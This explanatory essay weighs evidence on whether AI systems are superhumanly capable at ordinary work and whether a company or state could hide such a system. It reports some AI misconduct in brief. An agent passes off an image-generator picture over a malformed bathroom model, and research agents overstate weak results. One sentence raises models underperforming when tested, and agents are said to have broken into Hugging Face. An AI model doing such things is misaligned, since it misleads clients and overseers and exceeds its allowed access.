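Mistakes also do more harm in driving than in mathematics. Claude could try 650 bad ideas in August and throw them all away, because a failed proof hurts nobody and a checker catches the errors. A car that misjudged one junction in 650 would soon kill someone. LeCun's comparison with teenage drivers is about how quickly people learn from little experience. Reliability and fast learning have little to do with physical ability, so a machine could lack both even in work that it does entirely on a screen. Understanding AI raises that possibility with hypothetical models that can solve the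 hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

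## How systems perform at ordinary work

Most paid work is more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem. The couple may not know what they want, suppliers cancel, and no software can check whether the plan is right. A system with superhuman general capability would plan weddings better than the best human planners. To find out how close current systems are to doing ordinary work this well, researchers have studied programmers who use AI at work and given AI agents whole projects to finish alone.

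### Programmers with AI tools

Programming should suit language models well, because developers can train them on enormous amounts of code and check much of their work automatically. In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. They believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, according to the blogger Dubach.

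In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4 per cent for the new ones. For both groups, the margin of error includes a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

METR thinks these estimates are unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. The first trial's 19 per cent slowdown is now a poor estimate of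 how AI affects programmers' speed, but that trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that ended with models such as Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

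AI may not have caused all of that. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated an increase of 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice. The company was also an unusually likely place to find a benefit, because it did not limit what developers could spend on AI.

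The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code accomplished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang came closer to measuring this in research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

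Most of the extra code may still have been useful. A release can contain more improvements than it used to, and downloads depend on how much software people want, which doesn't rise just because programmers write more. But a company can't infer its gain in useful output from the amount of code its programmers produce.

### Projects for paying clients

A programmer who works faster with AI still does part of the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole projects on their own. The benchmark has 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's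 and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. By 10 November, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

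Some of the improvement came from better harnesses and bigger budgets. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and had a second AI agent criticise its drafts. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the $633 the freelancers charged on average. But customers get the harness too, so they still benefit from the improvement.

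The human level is below 100 per cent, because a second competent freelancer would not match or beat the original every time. Nobody has measured how often one would. The researchers kept 240 of 550 projects, partly by choosing work of professional quality. The automation rate also includes work that equals the freelancer's as well as work that surpasses it, so even a perfect score would not establish superhuman ability.

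The agents' failures are still serious. In the early results, 46 per cent of failed projects were of poor quality and 36 per cent were incomplete, and some were both. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was supposed to deliver a picture of a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model was malformed, but the picture came from an image generator and looked attractive, so a client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

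The projects also leave out much of what freelancers do. Scale Labs excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

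Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but met only 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), tested those two models and four others, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

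Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and the testers knew exactly what they wanted. But the results are some of the most direct evidence about the newest models. They count against the claim that these models do office work better than the best people, because an Epoch employee routinely meets the standard.

### Large jobs that agents have finished

Agents have also completed jobs far larger than anything in these tests. In one, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. Bun has about half a million lines of code, so the agents ported roughly 45,000 lines a day, which no individual programmer could do. Ports suit AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and the agents can compare the two as they work.

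Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Anthropic's account of an experiment in which one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. They produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, permanent file storage and network support. It is only a prototype, and Anthropic chose which experiment to publicise, but a person who built it alone in eight days would be one of the most productive programmers in history.

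Business work is harder to judge. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about cities' planned parks and water projects. To write the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. This is a lot of competent work from a two-sentence request, but no one can know in the first week whether people will pay for the newsletter.

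Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, defining AGI for this purpose as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

### Research papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on AI research, a job that matters a great deal to forecasts of rapid AI progress. They found two teams who had written papers on AI but not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the findings. They gave each paper's central question to the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The two teams then reviewed what the agent wrote.

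The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents proposed sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, although they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had warned them about many of the flaws the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

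The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on their research, while the agents had six days. Peer review is inconsistent too. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. But these scores were too low to be borderline, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared.

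These two papers help explain how AI could be speeding up research inside Anthropic without replacing the researchers, since a system that takes over the engineering leaves people more time to decide which experiments are worth running. But two papers on two models that have since been replaced can't show that AI is unable to do research.

### Why a high score may not become finished work

One common explanation is that errors compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is

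0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. A test that asks for one step at a time would give this agent a score of 99.

The calculation leaves out noticing and fixing mistakes, which can matter as much as avoiding them. If the same agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90 per cent.

Results on long professional tasks partly fit the explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4 per cent with partial credit on the 122 tasks of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, but fully passed only 45.9 per cent. On the Remote Labor Index, however, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, though such projects presumably involve more steps. Fable 5.2's operating system is even harder to reconcile with simple compounding of errors. If that job took 10,000 steps and the model got 99.9 per cent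 of them right without repairing any mistakes, its chance of success would have been about 1 in 22,000. Agents evidently do repair many of their errors, at least when a crash or failed test makes them obvious, but an error such as a badly proportioned bathroom produces no such signal.

Uncorrected errors count against a system's ability. An accountant who made one serious mistake in every set of accounts would be bad at her job, even if she got every other entry right.

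An agent may also fail because it lacks information that everyone in the office has. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference. If a model fails because the company didn't give it the documents it needed, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability, since even a brilliant new employee would fail without them. But the employee would ask colleagues and still remember the answers next month, so a model that doesn't ask, or can't retain what it learns, has a real limitation.

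Clients often can't say exactly what they want, and benchmarks usually remove this difficulty by providing a detailed brief. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He is one experienced user, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Such a misunderstanding counts against the model's ability only if a good human assistant would have understood the request.

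People also have to check what AI produces. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but this measure misses faults that nobody has discovered yet. Checking AI's work can also take more effort than checking a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code.

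AI can't yet reliably take over the checking from humans. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, while the humans accepted 8.3 per cent.

Suppose a job takes a person d hours, checking an AI agent's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is acceptable with probability s. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, using the agent takes

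c + (1 − s)d

hours of human time on average. This is less than d whenever s is greater than c/d. For a job of 11.5 hours that takes an hour to check, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than about 9 per cent of the time. At Fable 5.2's 41 per cent, the average falls to about 7 hours 45 minutes. So an agent can be well worth using even if it fails at most jobs, provided that checking is quick and catches the failures.

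If people check a system's work because they can't predict its mistakes, the need for checking is evidence against the system's ability. When the law requires a human signature, or a company would insist on a second opinion whoever did the work, that need only limits how the system can be used.

Slow adoption by firms is not evidence of what AI can do, because a company that has never tried a system hasn't tested its ability. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from only 18 to 22 per cent over eight months on the same Census question. Programmers are a partial exception, because over 70 per cent of them were using AI daily in 2026. If AI could already do their whole job better than they can, reluctance to try it would not explain why they are still employed.

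### Whether the economy would show it

Sceptics often argue that superhuman AI would have visible effects on the economy. Employers would replace their most expensive staff with it, output would surge, and the first companies to adopt it would make enormous profits. We see nothing on that scale, so they conclude that no such system exists.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd worries that if people insist we already have AGI, others will ask why things aren't crazier and decide that it isn't very important. He also says that OpenAI's economic definition of AGI is "clearly not reached".

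The employment data show small effects. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement.

Freelancers should feel the effects earlier, because a client who no longer needs them can stop placing orders. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT came out. The study ended in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the best current models.

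Beginners seem to have lost more work. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). But the total number of projects fell by 19.1 per cent, and these figures can't separate the effect of AI from a general decline in business on the site.

In PYMNTS's September survey, *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45 per cent of digital freelancers said they had more work than a year earlier, and 15 per cent said they had less. Of all respondents, 36.6 per cent said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI creates work, so the survey is more convincing, though it relies on freelancers' memories.

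AI adoption has grown faster than its reported effect on company profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

These figures are roughly what we would expect from systems that do some tasks very well but still need supervision. According to R&D World, Greg Brockman said earlier in 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent. If that were true and the remaining fifth took as long as before, a worker could do the job at most five times as fast, but the employer would still need the worker.

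The usual reply to the sceptics is that important technologies take decades to show up in economic output. The economist Paul David made the classic comparison with electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came after the First World War, when manufacturers put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their factories around the flow of work.

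Economists in 1900 who looked only at output could easily have concluded that electric motors didn't work. Computers followed a similar course. He and colleagues cite research showing that the large investments in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Todd adds that economic growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet.

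This is a strong defence of the claim that AI is a useful tool, but a much weaker defence of the claim that it has superhuman general capability. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but a system that surpassed the best managers, engineers and teachers could plan the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. If established companies were too slow to use it, someone could use it to start a competitor. Jensen Huang, who has said that AGI is here, put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

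Even a superhuman system would take time to affect employment and profits, because building permits, customers' trust and the supply of chips would limit how quickly it could be put to use. Most of the employment and profit figures reflect models from 2025 and early 2026. The lack of upheaval is good evidence that those models were not superhuman at most work, but very weak evidence about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Direct tests are much better evidence about these newer models, and on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 fell short of the freelancers on 59 per cent of projects.

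## Whether a superhuman system could exist unseen

All the tests of ordinary work used models available to outsiders, so they don't rule out that a company privately has a superhuman system.

AI companies have better models than the ones they sell, and the claim that a superhuman system exists unseen starts from that fact. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies, who describe the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. But the article also reports that these models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. This is evidence against a hidden superintelligence at Anthropic or OpenAI, but weaker evidence against superhuman general capability, which is a lower standard. It also can't rule out a project the sources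 didn't know about.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Three cases from 2026 have fairly good dates.

| Model | Inside the company | Outsiders learn of it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use from 24 February | Late March, through a leak | 7 April, to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | In testing by late July | About 1 August | 3 September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | In training from 28 August | 8 September | None by 24 November |

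The first row comes mostly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI全新模型Astra曝光* (2026) repeats a report by The Information that Sam Altman had shown Astra to officials in Washington that week. Astra must have existed for some time before then, so it was unreleased for at least the five weeks between the demonstration and the release. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the start date for the mathematics model. Five days after Astra's release, the company called this model "significantly more capable" than Astra.

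Some gaps have been longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. People often guess that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, and these cases are consistent with that.

A long wait before release doesn't always mean that a company's internal model is far ahead of its public one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger runs until 28 August. Such a pause delays the public model, but it also slows improvement of the internal one. Rivals also keep releasing models, so a model that a company holds back may no longer be better than those people can buy.

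Mythos Preview allows a rare comparison between a withheld model and the public models of the same month. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists the scores. On a test of following connections through very long texts, Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and the best public model 38.7. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, it beat the best public model by 56.8 to 44.4. But it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 94.5 to 94.3 on graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.4 by 97.6 to 95.2 on the American mathematical olympiad. Scores that close to 100 can't show a large lead even if there is one. Still, Mythos Preview looked like a good next model, and its testers did not find it to be a different kind of system.

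These cases are a biased sample because we can only list hidden models that later came to light. They are evidence of how long companies usually wait, but much weaker evidence of what a determined company could do to keep a model secret.

### What a lead of six months is worth

If time horizons double every T months, a model that is L months ahead has a horizon

2^(L/T)

times as long as the public one. With a doubling time of four months and a lead of six, that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, so the hidden model's would be about 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks. With the fastest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, the factor would be about 4.

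A horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, is 50 times as long as Astra's. Reaching it would take 5.6 doublings, so on the four-month trend a company hiding such a model would need a lead of almost two years. Even that model would fall well short of superhuman general capability.

The best closed models are a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so comparing the two shows what a lead of that length amounts to. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about the size of the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On tests of hacking ability, the gap is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Customers pay a lot for the more capable closed models, but nobody thinks those models are superintelligent.

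Exponential growth is a reason to doubt that a hidden superhuman system exists, because the trend limits how far ahead a company can get in a few months. People often cite the same growth as the reason to believe in such a system.

However, a new ability can appear after a modest improvement in the underlying model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity, the same measure as the loss in the scaling laws, of about 0.91. After OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, which is 16 per cent lower, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began to arrive one after another. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. A hidden model could therefore be superhuman in some field where the public models are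 mediocre, even with a lead of only a few months. Such surprises in nearly every field at once would be much harder to explain.

### An acceleration in secret

The estimate also assumes that progress inside the company follows the public trend. Suppose instead that AI systems took over most of a company's research and its models' horizon began to double every month. After six months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,560 hours. At the roughly twofold speedup that METR estimated for Anthropic, the horizon would double three times in six months and reach 320 hours. The belief in a hidden superhuman system depends on an acceleration much greater than anything METR found.

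A company that built a superhuman system might well want to hide it. The system would be worth more as a researcher than as a product, so the company would have less reason to sell access. Publicity might push rivals to race harder, tempt foreign spies to steal the model, or lead the government to shut the project down or take it over. Fear of what the model could do in the wrong hands would be another reason for secrecy. Mills reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have already debated whether to keep future models internal, although their worry is safety.

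Hiding it might also be easier than hiding earlier projects of this size, because much of the workforce would be software. An AI agent can't meet a journalist in private, and the company can read everything it writes and delete its memory of the work. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents running at once. A few trusted people could direct a lot of work this way while their colleagues kept improving the public models.

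The public might not believe an insider who revealed a superhuman system, which weakens the usual objection that somebody would talk. A researcher who announced that her company's AI was massively speeding up research would sound a lot like the company's advertising. To be convincing, she would need logs, internal correspondence or the results themselves, and if the acceleration lasted only a few months, it could be over before anyone had checked this evidence.

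A better objection is that a secret model would be hard to fund. Companies raise capital by showing investors growth in users and revenue, and a secret model has neither. Private investors have paid for enormous projects before (the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost about $54 billion), but they knew what they were buying. A company could get around this by selling weaker models and keeping the best for itself. That works as long as the weaker models stay competitive, but a rival that sells its best model would take the customers.

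Others doubt that there would be a sudden jump to hide. If research speeds up gradually, the public models will improve faster too, and outsiders will notice. OpenAI's loss curve steepened in 2026, and the company published it. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Mythos Preview was also a larger improvement than expected from Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that AI-accelerated research was not the cause, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

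The companies' behaviour so far doesn't look much like concealment. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains that OpenAI published its internal measurements even though they help competitors, because it wants shared safety limits. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale in November despite its "High" rating for AI self-improvement. A company that wanted to keep AI that can do research to itself probably wouldn't have sold access to that model. But openness in November doesn't guarantee openness the following spring, and Pachocki thinks that AI-driven research could bring a rapid series of advances "as soon as 2027".

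A model might also perform below its real ability when people test it, in which case even its makers could underestimate it.

### What a hidden project would leave behind

A large training run needs many chips. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra. If each used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw 200 megawatts, about as much as 150,000 American homes. Nobody can hide a data centre that size from satellites or the local electricity company. But a data centre that trains a secret model looks the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions, so an established AI company could start a secret project without building anything new.

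A secret project would have to take those chips from other uses, though, and customers might notice. In spring 2026 OpenAI closed its video generator Sora, saying it needed the GPUs for coding, business customers and an unreleased model. That same spring, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use Claude through some outside software, citing limited capacity. A secret project would cause shortages like these, but so would ordinary demand, so they are poor evidence either way.

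Judging by events in 2026, staff are the most likely source of a leak, but information can also get out by accident. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’*, two security researchers found a draft announcement of Mythos in a data store that Anthropic had mistakenly left public. The store held nearly 3,000 internal documents, and the model had been in use for only about a month. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell by 6 per cent or more on the news.

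The fluid-flow results leaked by rumour. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Buckmaster had their breakthrough on 15 August and that people at OpenAI had heard about it by 1 September. They had heard, wrongly, that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. A rumour can therefore travel between rival laboratories in about two weeks and still be inaccurate. None of these people was working under military secrecy, so a project with serious security would leak more slowly.

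Published revenue could reveal some uses of a superhuman system but not others. Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq and has to publish accounts, so a sudden fortune from, say, automated trading would raise questions. A project that only did AI research would earn nothing, and its cost would be hard to distinguish from many billions in other spending.

Discoveries would be the most striking sign of such a system if the company published or used them. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, people without access to its mathematics model could see that something had changed. But a finished proof doesn't show how the system reached it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who says people should treat claims that a single agent solved these problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model.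 A company that wanted secrecy could also avoid publishing or using its discoveries, but it would then get no benefit from them.

### How much the absence of signs should count

Suppose that before looking for any signs, you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some company has a hidden superhuman system. Suppose also that such a project would have a 30 per cent chance of leaving no convincing sign so far, and that if there is no project, the chance of seeing no convincing sign is 90 per cent, since false alarms happen. All three numbers are assumptions. Bayes' rule says:

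new odds = old odds × (chance of no signs if the system exists) / (chance of no signs if it doesn't).

The old probability of 10 per cent is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the fraction, 0.3/0.9 or one-third, gives new odds of 1 to 27, so the probability falls to about 3.6 per cent.

If a company had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the system hidden, the same calculation gives 9 per cent, so the silence is almost no evidence against the system's existence. People who disagree about whether a hidden superintelligence exists often disagree about the chance of keeping it hidden, or about the initial 10 per cent, and more examples of what public models can't do won't resolve either disagreement.

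A secret project is also more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. If we also assume a 20 per cent chance of exposure each month, a project has a 26 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 0.6 per cent chance of staying hidden for 23, which is roughly the lead it would need to reach a year-long horizon on the ordinary trend. This exaggerates the difference, because a project that has stayed hidden for a year is probably good at keeping secrets. Even so, the hypothesis requires either a slow project that stayed hidden for a very long time or a fast one that relied on an acceleration for which there is no good evidence.

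### Secret state projects

A government can hide things that a company can't. It doesn't need customers or investors, it can threaten leakers with prison, and it can use discoveries in secret intelligence work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed secret from the American public until August 1945, although Soviet spies had infiltrated it well before then.

A state would still need the chips, the power and people who know how to train frontier models, most of whom now work for a few companies. If it recruited those people, their colleagues would notice. If it took over a company's best model instead, it would start with that company's lead, probably a matter of months. Officials in Washington saw Astra only weeks before the public did. People would also notice if a model were taken away from its users. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that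 American export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which was widely available, and the restricted Mythos.

A state whose companies are behind would have to catch up before it had any lead to hide. The best open-weight model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A Chinese state project that started from that level would have to make up half a year, unless China has much better models that it doesn't publish.

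For a state project, then, it is reasonable to start with a lower probability and to treat the absence of visible signs as weaker evidence. If you started at 2 per cent and thought a state with such a system had a 60 per cent chance of leaving no visible sign, seeing none would lower your estimate only to about 1.2 per cent.
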